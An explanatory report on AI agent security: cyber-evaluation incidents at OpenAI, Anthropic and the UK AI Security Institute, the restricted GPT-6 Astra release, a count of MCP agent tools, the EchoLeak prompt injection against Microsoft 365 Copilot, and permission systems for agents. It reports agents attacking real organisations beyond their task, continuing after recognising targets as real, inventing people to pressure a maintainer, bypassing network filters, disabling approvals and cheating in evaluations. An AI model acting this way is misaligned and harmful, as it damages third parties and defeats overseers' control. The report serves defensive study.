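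Shorter lists still help. After the attack, OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and initially blocked all their outbound network access. It also wants several independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three controls and each fails against one agent in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail against one agent in a thousand. But with 1,200 agents trying, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. It mattered that the agents could communicate, because an agent that got through could use a message board to tell the others how.

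### Similar incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude entered the systems of three real organisations without breaking out of its test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment, the machines had internet access although the prompt stated that they had none, so Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

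The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The Australian Medicare portal case also raises the question of who should tell a system's owner about an intrusion.

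The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The prompt named several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

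In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

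### From tests to ordinary use

These incidents show that current agents can attack real systems without anyone asking them to, and that some continue after recognising that the target is real. They do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The share of affected runs was about one in 23,500 at Anthropic and one in 12 at AISI, but neither figure applies to an office assistant, because the agents had orders to attack something, their developers' filters were off, and some faced tasks with no permitted solution. At OpenAI, some also had far more computing power for reasoning than customers can buy.

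OpenAI tried to measure the effect of some of these conditions. It found that using the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. In the runs OpenAI checked, a separate model that reviews risky tool calls would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The results support the case for controls outside the model, but they are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards.

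Most office tasks give an agent far less reason to cheat. But an agent at work often starts with real credentials and access to its owner's mail, while the agents in the tests first had to find a way to get such access. Cheating also extends beyond one unusual research model. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports an earlier AISI finding that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

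### Pauses and a restricted release

Both companies responded partly by halting work on models. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. OpenAI took more steps over the following two months.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the internal research model |
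| 7 August | Stated that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model, Astra |
| 18 August | Announced a pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level |
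| 3 September | Began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Paused training and other tool use for its most capable models, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The company used the time to secure its research systems. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

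"Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version assigns the level to a model based on what it can do when equipped with tools. To qualify, the model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given a general goal.

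The evidence for the designation is strong but uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, the company built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also finds that the model clearly outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. But most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

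OpenAI announced that it was releasing Astra in stages, first to selected organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. This kind of restriction lets the developer sell a model for office work and programming while withholding the functions it considers most dangerous. The restriction depends on the filters recognising dangerous requests and on nobody stealing the model.

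Astra also stayed within its task more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with difficult or impossible tasks. Without production safeguards, Sol exceeded the permitted scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. Some of Astra's flags directly concern the other layers. In one case, it enabled every available action and turned off approval for each before scheduling an automated job.

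AISI's September test points the other way. With OpenAI's cyber filters off and everything simulated, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. (A supply-chain attack targets software that others build on.) Part of the gap may reflect skill, because completing an attack requires both attempting it and succeeding:

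P(completed) = P(attempted) × P(success if attempted)

If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, success rates of 97% for Astra and 21% for Sol would produce almost exactly these figures. A model could make fewer attempts than its predecessor and still complete more attacks. Socket, a security company, concludes that the favourable results apply to the settings tested and do not establish that Astra will stay within its scope elsewhere. The difference between OpenAI's result of zero and AISI's 29.2% supports this conclusion.

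OpenAI's problems in training continued after it released GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September an agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India (September 2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then paused training, which is the second pause in the table. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI withheld this model because of its conduct, whereas it had limited GPT-6 Astra because of its capability. Conduct is harder to contain by restricting a few functions, since an agent can exceed its scope in any task.

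### How long a release restriction lasts

Release control has no effect on a model that its developer never intended to release. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack did its damage while only a few people, all inside OpenAI, were using it. AISI warns that capable agents can cause harm in internal research as well as through misuse of public products. For unreleased models, preventing harm depends on limiting tools and network access and on monitoring each run.

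A restriction on a released model is useful only until others offer the same capability unrestricted. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters, and nobody can recall it. AISI and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, both estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". Open-weight models may lag by more or less in cyberattacks than in general ability, so a developer cannot know exactly how long a restriction will remain useful.

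Supporters of restricted release reply that defenders can use those months to search their own software with the strongest models and fix what they find before attackers have anything comparable. As a hypothetical example, suppose that defenders find and fix a fifth of the remaining serious flaws each month. They will have fixed 59% of them after four months and 83% after eight. If only half of all users install the fixes, the average user will have fixes for only about 30% of the flaws after four months. The value of a delay therefore depends on what defenders do with it, including the slow work of updating old systems.

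Defenders also need access to strong models, but the safeguards on those models can block their work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. OpenAI plans to widen defenders' access to Astra and loosen its cyber safeguards for them through a programme called Daybreak. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves, and to do so before they need it.

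## The UK count of 177,000 agent tools

OpenAI could restrict GPT-6 Astra because it controls who gets the model. Nobody has comparable control over the tools agents use, since anyone can write and publish an MCP server. To find out what already exists, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 (Stein 2026, *How are AI agents used?*). The study is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which wants early signs of agents making payments.

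Stein counts tools because they determine an agent's "action space", the set of actions it can take. A model prone to deception can mislead its user without tools, but it needs a tool to empty an account or delete a database.

### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, a user's mark of interest, and added more from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discard anything that was not a working server with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates. The model also extracted each tool's name and description from the documentation. Stein collected the documentation once per server, in October 2025 or February 2026, so the data do not show how a server changed over time.

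Claude then sorted the tools by their direct impact. The categories come from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools plan or calculate, and action tools change something outside the model. On a server that handles files, "read_file" is a perception tool and "edit_file" is an action tool. Claude also labelled each server as narrow-purpose if it works in a constrained environment, such as one company's API, or general-purpose if it gives access to the web or a whole computer.

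To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of 18,796 work tasks. The list is too long for a single prompt, so Claude chose one of 12 broad areas, then one of about 33 clusters within it, then one of about 47 tasks within that cluster. Each task belongs to an occupation, and O\*NET has asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation. Stein calls an occupation high-stakes if it scores above 75 out of 100. The score covers the whole occupation, so a tool that processes medical images can receive a doctor's score even though it cannot prescribe anything.

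Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples of 100 tools or servers each, without seeing Claude's answers. Fleiss' kappa measures how much they agreed with each other, from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for complete agreement.

| Label | People agreed with Claude | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Broad area of work, per tool | 74% | 0.57 |
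| General-purpose or narrow-purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| Degree of autonomy in payments | 83% | 0.42 |

The labels for perception, reasoning and action are fairly reliable. The label for general-purpose servers is weaker, because people often disagreed about which servers qualified. Claude also had little text to work from. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that half of the MCP tools it examined had descriptions of ten tokens or fewer. However, Stein also gave Claude a summary of the whole server.

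### Weighting the tools by downloads

Many published tools have hardly any users. Stein therefore weighted tools by monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the standard sources of packages for JavaScript and Python. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had such data. The calculation treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it:

Share of action tools = Σ(D × a) / Σ(D × n)

D is a server's number of downloads, a is its number of action tools, n is its total number of tools, and the sums run over all servers. Suppose a mail server has 10 tools, 3 of them for actions, and 100 downloads. A browser server has 20 tools, 18 of them for actions, and 400 downloads. Action tools make up 21 of the 30 tools, or 70%, but when each tool is weighted by its server's downloads, they make up 7,500 of 9,000, or 83%. The weighted share would be the same even if everyone who installed the browser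 server used it only to read web pages.

Downloads count how often a tool is installed, which can differ greatly from how often it is used. A trader who installs a payment server once and makes a thousand payments adds one download, while a company that installs a browser tool on a new virtual machine for every test may add a thousand without ever using the tool. The figures also omit cached copies and the ready-made connectors that people switch on in a chatbot. Stein checked the download figures against usage counts from Smithery, where tools for software and IT made up 80% of uses, compared with 90% of downloads. The download figures therefore overrepresent programmers, and Stein warns that they may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

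### More action, and wider access

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Early growth came mainly from tools for particular programs, and later growth from tools that operate a browser or a computer. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, so the change is much larger in what people install than in what developers have published.

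The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a post about the same study, puts the start of the rise at 24%. Stein gives no reason for the difference. Several other figures also differ by a point or two, and the post's series on payments ends a month earlier, so the post may use an earlier version of the data. Both starting values are uncertain because few people were installing these servers at the time. Downloads were about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026. The conclusion is the same whether the increase is 38 or 41 percentage points.

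General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads involved action capabilities. General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of those published, which again suggests a change in what people install.

This smaller rise is less certain because a few servers dominate the data. Thirteen servers account for 79.3% of npm downloads, or about 6% each on average, so two average servers from this group have a combined share larger than the nine-point rise. If Claude mislabelled two that became popular late in the period, much of the rise could disappear. The increase in action tools is too large for that, and its labels are more reliable.

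### Following the payment tools

Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Finance is the exception, with more action tools than Stein's overall pattern predicts for high-stakes occupations. Stein had Claude grade every server by how independently it can make payments. Level 0 servers have no payment function, and a supervisor might intervene at a different place for each of the other levels.

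| Level | What the server can do | Who could stop a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Show balances, invoices or past payments | Nobody needs to, since it cannot pay |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link | The person asked to pay |
| 3 | Pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal | That company |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example from a cryptocurrency wallet | Whoever controls the wallet or the agent |

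According to the UK AI Security Institute, the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Stein's series starts at 47 and reaches 1,578 in February 2026. Its caption describes servers with "any tools for payments", so the total may include some that only display invoices.

The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, while the number of all public tools grew about 36-fold. The comparison is rough because it sets servers against tools, but it doesn't suggest that payments grew faster than everything else. Supervisors have more reason to look at the mix of payment tools than at their growth, in particular the trend towards cryptocurrency tools that make payments directly and often irreversibly.

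A supervisor can use the count to spot new kinds of agent action several months before most people can use them, without waiting for someone to report an accident. A wallet server for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025. The official version followed in April, and Coinbase announced an agent wallet on its website in mid-2025. A calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered a ready-made calendar tool and eight months before OpenAI did.

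The next step is to find out whether anyone uses such a server for real payments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level 4 server has 500 installations and that 2% of them each handle $10,000 a month in live payments. Agents would then be moving $100,000 a month through the server. The count provides only the number of installations. The other two figures have to come from interviews, surveys or the records of payment companies and model providers. Stein considers these sources better suited to detailed questions but slower or harder to obtain. For financial stability, Stein would also track agents' share of all transactions and how far their actions coincide, because many agents withdrawing money at once could cause a kind of bank run.

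Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. She mentions the Bank's work with the AI Security Institute but does not present the tool count as the reason for the request. She adds that financial firms have not yet adopted agents in a way that threatens the whole system. Stein's count of 1,578 payment servers is compatible with this, because developers can publish servers before any bank adopts them.

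### Registering or certifying tools

A regulator could go further and require high-stakes tools to be on a register. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for large transfers, but doesn't propose a register. The register might record who publishes a payment tool, its level, the current version of its code and whom to contact after an incident. Certification would add an independent test of that version. Either would place duties on toolmakers, who fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act.

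Registration looks most practical for established companies. Servers from firms such as PayPal, Stripe and Google provide 8,469 of the tools, under 5%, but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A regulator can identify and contact these firms. The remaining tools come from many other publishers, including individuals who may live anywhere, and new tools are becoming easier to make. The share of new servers with detectable help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

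Copied code makes tools harder to certify. Kim and colleagues compared the code of thousands of MCP projects and manually checked samples of the most similar pairs. They confirmed 60% of the sampled pairs as clones under one measure of similarity and 85% under another. These percentages apply only to the most similar pairs, so they don't measure the share of all tools that are copies. But many tools in a register could be copied from one unsafe template, and withdrawing one tool's certificate would leave the other copies available. A register would have to trace shared code as well as names.

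A register would also need someone to enforce it. For level 3 tools, the payment company could refuse requests from unregistered software. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton (2025) argues that the financial system offers practical, reversible chokepoints for monitoring and controlling agents. But a level 4 tool that sends cryptocurrency straight from a wallet bypasses the payment company, so a register alone would do little to stop a publisher who ignores it.

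### Private tools and Cohere's larger collection

A bank's internal payment tool would be among the most consequential in the country, but it would probably never appear on GitHub. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that companies use internal MCP servers more than public ones. Some servers are unknown even to the companies whose computers they run on. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half the developers had at least one MCP server and some servers were missing from the central inventory. A financial supervisor can require a bank to disclose its tools, so a public count is more useful for learning about publishers and users outside the supervisor's reach.

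Even the public supply is much larger than Stein's total. In May 2026, the AI company Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings in seven directories (*Automation’s Early Footprint*, 2026). That is nearly four times as many as Stein found three months earlier, but the supply did not necessarily quadruple. Stein relied mainly on GitHub and excluded projects without a star, while Cohere searched more directories. Both found that tools for software and computing dominate.

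Cohere measures only the supply of tools, not how many people use them. It mainly tests whether a tool can carry out a whole O\*NET task by itself, and only 2.6% of the tools, or about 18,000, can. Of 923 occupations, 419 had no tools. These results concern job automation and are a poor guide to danger. For example, a tool that transfers money could empty an account, yet it may fail Cohere's test because it completes only one step of an accountant's task.

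The collection could still help a regulator notice new kinds of tools. Cohere found a substantial group of tools that exist only to run other agents, such as by registering them, finding them or managing their identities. A regulator working from a list of human occupations would have no reason to look for these.

### Tools that can do almost anything

The payment count can miss general-purpose tools that could be used to make payments, and a larger collection would not fix this. Stein's instructions for grading payment servers include the example of Desktop Commander, which runs any command and controls the mouse and keyboard. It receives level 0 because payments are not its purpose, but an agent using it on a computer where someone has logged in to a bank could still make a transfer. A server that can only create payment links gets a higher level, although it can do far less.

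Such tools are also among the most popular. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, lists two browser tools, Browser Use and Playwright MCP, among the ten leading MCP servers. Agents use these two tools to click buttons and fill in forms, partly because many websites have no usable API. A classifier would probably label the command and package tools used in the Hugging Face attack as ordinary software work.

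A second scheme in NIST's publication reflects risk more closely. It classifies tools by whether they can only read or also write, and by whether they work in a trusted or an untrusted environment. A coding agent in a trusted repository and an agent operating a computer on the open internet can both write freely, but they fall into different categories. A public count cannot apply this scheme reliably, because the deployer chooses the environment after downloading the tool. NIST likewise notes that any classification by risk depends on the conditions of deployment.

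Stein accepts that a count of tools will show less about particular sectors as general-purpose tools spread, and that it would stop being useful if agents built their own tools as needed. As one remedy, Stein proposes tracking skills, which are published instructions for carrying out a particular workflow with an agent's tools. A skill for filing tax returns through a browser would show a purpose that the browser tool's description does not. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) does this by matching publicly shared skills on GitHub to 17,951 O\*NET tasks in 748 occupations. But publishing a skill is optional, and a user can type the same instructions into a private conversation. Stein also suggests that agent systems could set permissions according to the context of each call, so that the same browser tool might read a news site freely but need approval before confirming a bank transfer.

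## Microsoft 365 Copilot: permissions for an assistant that reads mail

An assistant can leak data even if it mainly reads and answers questions. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using its user's mail, files and other work data. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw it named EchoLeak. An outsider could send the user an email containing planted text, and when the user later asked Copilot a question, that text could lead Copilot to expose data the user was entitled to read. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) defines a "zero-click" attack as one that needs no action from the user.

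### Severity, repair and known harm

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The copy of the entry at GCVE (2025) includes two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both ratings are based on an easy attack over the network, by someone without an account, that causes a serious loss of confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also assumed that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

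Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, about four months after the report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June.

Nobody is known to have suffered harm. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that no one had exploited the flaw in the wild, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Neither account would include an attack that nobody noticed, and outsiders have few ways to look for one in a service Microsoft hosts.

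Copilot has had similar problems since. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, published on 4 June 2026, describes another flaw through which an outsider could inject commands and obtain information. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* has the same title. That title can cover flaws with quite different causes, so its reuse does not mean that the 2025 repair failed.

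### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Ordinary access control checks whether a person may use a resource, so an assistant working on an employee's behalf may open any file she may open. In EchoLeak, the mail system correctly accepted a message from outside, and Copilot was allowed to read that message and the employee's files and to answer her. Data could leave the company even if every check gave the correct result.

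Access control did not check whose text had made Copilot look for the data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim's researchers, who argued that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to "relate to privileged data". This is an older problem that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, attributes the danger to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would prevent this kind of theft, but some removals limit the assistant more than others. An office assistant without private data is of little use, and one that ignores outside mail cannot help with most correspondence. Closing the outgoing channel is the least limiting choice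 for an assistant that only answers questions, but an agent whose job is to write to clients cannot work without that channel.

EchoLeak also shows a limit of sorting tools by whether they read or act. Copilot's answer could itself leak data, so no tool for sending mail was needed. A supervisor who looked only for action tools would have missed the risk.

Microsoft (2025) describes defences at several points in this chain: software that detects planted instructions, controls on which data the assistant can reach, requests for the user's consent, and blocks on known methods of sending data out. Detection is probabilistic, since a classifier may miss a new wording. The blocks are deterministic, always giving the same decision for the same input, but they cover only methods already identified. In August 2026, Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026)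 described new mail-side protection against injections and a new policy for preventing data loss. Microsoft advises developers to assume that some attacks will still succeed and to give agents only short-lived privileges.

That advice is hard to follow with identity systems built for human staff. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The institution's identity system had no way to limit a credential to one agent's task, so the agents received service accounts with far more rights than they needed. Access reviews then found rights that no job role could justify. This is a practitioners' account of one deployment, but the same problem is likely wherever companies assign rights by job description.

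### Allow, ask or deny for each call

The most common form of permission is a decision about each tool call before it runs. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a harness for agents that work on local files and tools, write the decision as a function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

The arguments are the inputs of the call, such as an email's recipient. The state is what the harness knows about the current session, including its mode. The policy is the set of rules in force. Agentao goes through the rules in a fixed order:

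1. Deny any action on a list of things that are unsafe in all circumstances.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that can change something.
3. Deny the call if a restriction for this particular run forbids it.
4. Otherwise apply the first matching rule from the application that contains the agent.
5. If there is none, apply the first matching rule of the current mode.
6. If no rule matches, ask when the tool's own settings require confirmation, and allow the call when they do not.

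The order matters. If an application has a general rule allowing all email above a rule denying email to competitors, the general rule matches first and a message to a competitor goes out. If the employer instead enters the ban as a restriction for the run, Agentao reaches it at step 3 and stops the message.

Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative, though they do not claim that it formally guarantees safety. It rejects malformed calls and unknown tools. Its weak point is step 6, which lets a known tool that matches no rule run unless someone has marked it as needing confirmation. An administrator who forgets to mark a new payment tool has in effect approved every payment.

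Rules on arguments can make a broad tool much narrower. Sharma and Grossman (2026) explain in *AC4A* that Progent, another system of this type, can restrict an email tool to specific recipients. They object that such a rule applies to only one tool. If the agent can also reach the mailbox through a browser, the employer needs a second rule for the browser, where the arguments of a call may be only the position of a click.

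### Permissions on resources

AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's system, attaches permissions to the data or service that the agent tries to use. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a hierarchy, so a permission for 2026 includes June, and one for June includes 29 June. Each application defines its own hierarchy and actions, commonly read, write and create.

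When an agent calls an API, a function supplied by the application translates the call into the permissions it needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted:

Remaining = Need − Have

AC4A allows the call only if the agent's permissions fully cover every required action. If an agent wants to read the calendar from 15 June to 15 July but has permission only for June, AC4A refuses the call because 1 to 15 July is not covered.

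The result depends on how precisely the application describes its calls. Suppose a user grants access to the days from 1 January to 15 February, and the agent requests exactly those days. If the application's function rounds up to whole months, AC4A will block this harmless request because the user hasn't granted access to the second half of February. Reporting too little is worse. If the function reports only January when the call also reads into February, AC4A can't detect the error, and the agent sees days that the user never meant to share.

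For agents that use a browser, a configuration file links parts of a web page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A hides the parts the agent lacks permission for. An agent with permission to read June's events can see them in Outlook Calendar, but not the button for saving a new event. The same permission therefore works whether the agent uses the calendar's API or its website, which matters because a browser tool can do almost anything its user can.

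Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this by having an agent book a flight with Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could read the calendar for June but not July, and could not add an event on 29 June. It needed separate permissions to search for flights, book flight DL 1847 and read the credit card. The same limits applied to the API agent and the browser agent. The researchers provoked the forbidden requests themselves, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works in those cases, but not how many ordinary tasks it would interrupt.

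Maintenance is the main practical difficulty, as Sharma and Grossman acknowledge. They wrote a working configuration for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. Any part of a page that the configuration does not mention stays visible by default. This is convenient for logos and menus, but after a redesign it could expose a private entry that the old configuration no longer matches.

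Permissions in AC4A also last until someone removes them. If a user grants write access to a date so that the agent can move one meeting, the agent can later delete another meeting that day. Permissions that expire after one use would help, although someone would then have to decide when a task needs a second one. Spending limits are also awkward, because a rule allowing purchases under $200 requires the application to define those purchases as a separate resource.

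Writing these permissions by hand takes work, so AC4A can have a language model propose them from a description such as "access to calendar for July". In its safer settings, the user reviews the proposal. In a setting called YOLO, the system grants whatever permission the agent lacks and lets it try again. Sharma and Grossman describe this setting as insecure except that it leaves a log. A planted instruction could manipulate the model that writes the permissions as easily as the one that acts. Conseca, a related system, reduces this risk by showing the model that writes the policy only trusted material, such as the user's request, and not web pages or similar content.

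### Rules on whole sequences

Some violations appear only when two permitted steps occur together. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled "Policies on Paths", give the example of a database query followed by an email to an outsider. They define an agent's path as the sequence of steps it has taken, with the input and output of each. A policy is then a function:

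π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

| Input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity and registered details | Purchasing assistant, owned by the procurement team |
| P | The path so far | Opened the contract, then searched for an address |
| s\* | The next action that the agent proposes | Send an email to a supplier |
| Σ | Facts shared across all agents in the organisation | Another agent has handled data from the same confidential deal |

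The output is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. In practice most policies would return only 0 or 1. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor can later repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

Ordinary access control is a special case where the function uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction in the prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because the model may disobey it.

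A component called the policy engine combines the results of all policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

Depending on v, it allows the action, blocks it, or steers the agent, for example by pausing for a person's approval. If two policies have values of 0.2 and 0.3, v is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44.

The formula treats the policies as independent, which can make it too strict. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a v of 0.65. If all ten respond to the same minor concern, the real probability of a violation may be close to 0.1, yet the engine could block the action. Kaptein and colleagues list such interactions among the unsolved problems and recommend running new policies in a log-only mode before letting them block anything.

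*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. Its example software comes from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. Kyvvu's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but they are not yet measured probabilities. Turning them into probabilities would require many recorded paths in which people have marked the real violations.

The approach also assumes that every relevant action passes through the policy engine. An agent that can write code might bypass it, much as OpenAI's agents found routes outside their permitted tools. Even when the agent isn't trying to evade the engine, a script that reads a file and sends it may appear to the engine as a single step called "run code".

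### A contract and a supplier

Consider a purchasing agent that may read the company's confidential contract with one supplier and may also send email to a second supplier. The company wants to prevent the agent from writing to the second supplier once it has read the contract, because the message could reveal the first supplier's prices. The path rule is:

π = 1 if the agent proposes an outside email and its path includes reading the contract; otherwise π = 0

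| Form of permission | Read the contract | Email the second supplier, contract unread | Email the second supplier after reading the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call rule on tool and arguments | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| AC4A permission on resources | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Rule on the path | Pass (0) | Pass (0) | Block (1) |

Under the per-call rule, the tool is permitted and the recipient is on the list. Under AC4A, the agent has permission to read the contract and to create messages to this supplier, and it keeps both permissions after using them. A careful user could withdraw the message permission before the agent opens the contract, but AC4A does not do so automatically.

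The difference between per-call rules and path rules is less sharp than it appears in the table. Agentao's decision function includes the session state, so a per-call rule can also deny the email if the harness records "contract read" in that state and the rule checks for it. Kaptein and colleagues likewise expect most policies to rely on a short running record, such as the highest confidentiality level so far, rather than search the entire path each time.

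A company could also catch the email by asking about all outgoing mail, but this creates many more requests. Suppose the agent writes 200 emails to the second supplier in a month, ten of them after reading the contract, and one of those ten reveals a price.

| Rule | Approval requests | Legitimate emails lost | Is the revealing email stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all email | 0 | 0 | No |
| Deny all email | 0 | 199 | Yes |
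| Ask about every email | 200 | 0 | If the reviewer notices |
| Ask after the contract | 10 | 0 | If the reviewer notices |
| Block after the contract | 0 | 9 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Blocking emails after the agent has read the contract stops nine harmless ones, perhaps including one that only confirms a delivery date, because the rule depends only on what the agent has read. Asking a reviewer instead avoids this loss, provided that the reviewer still reads the requests.

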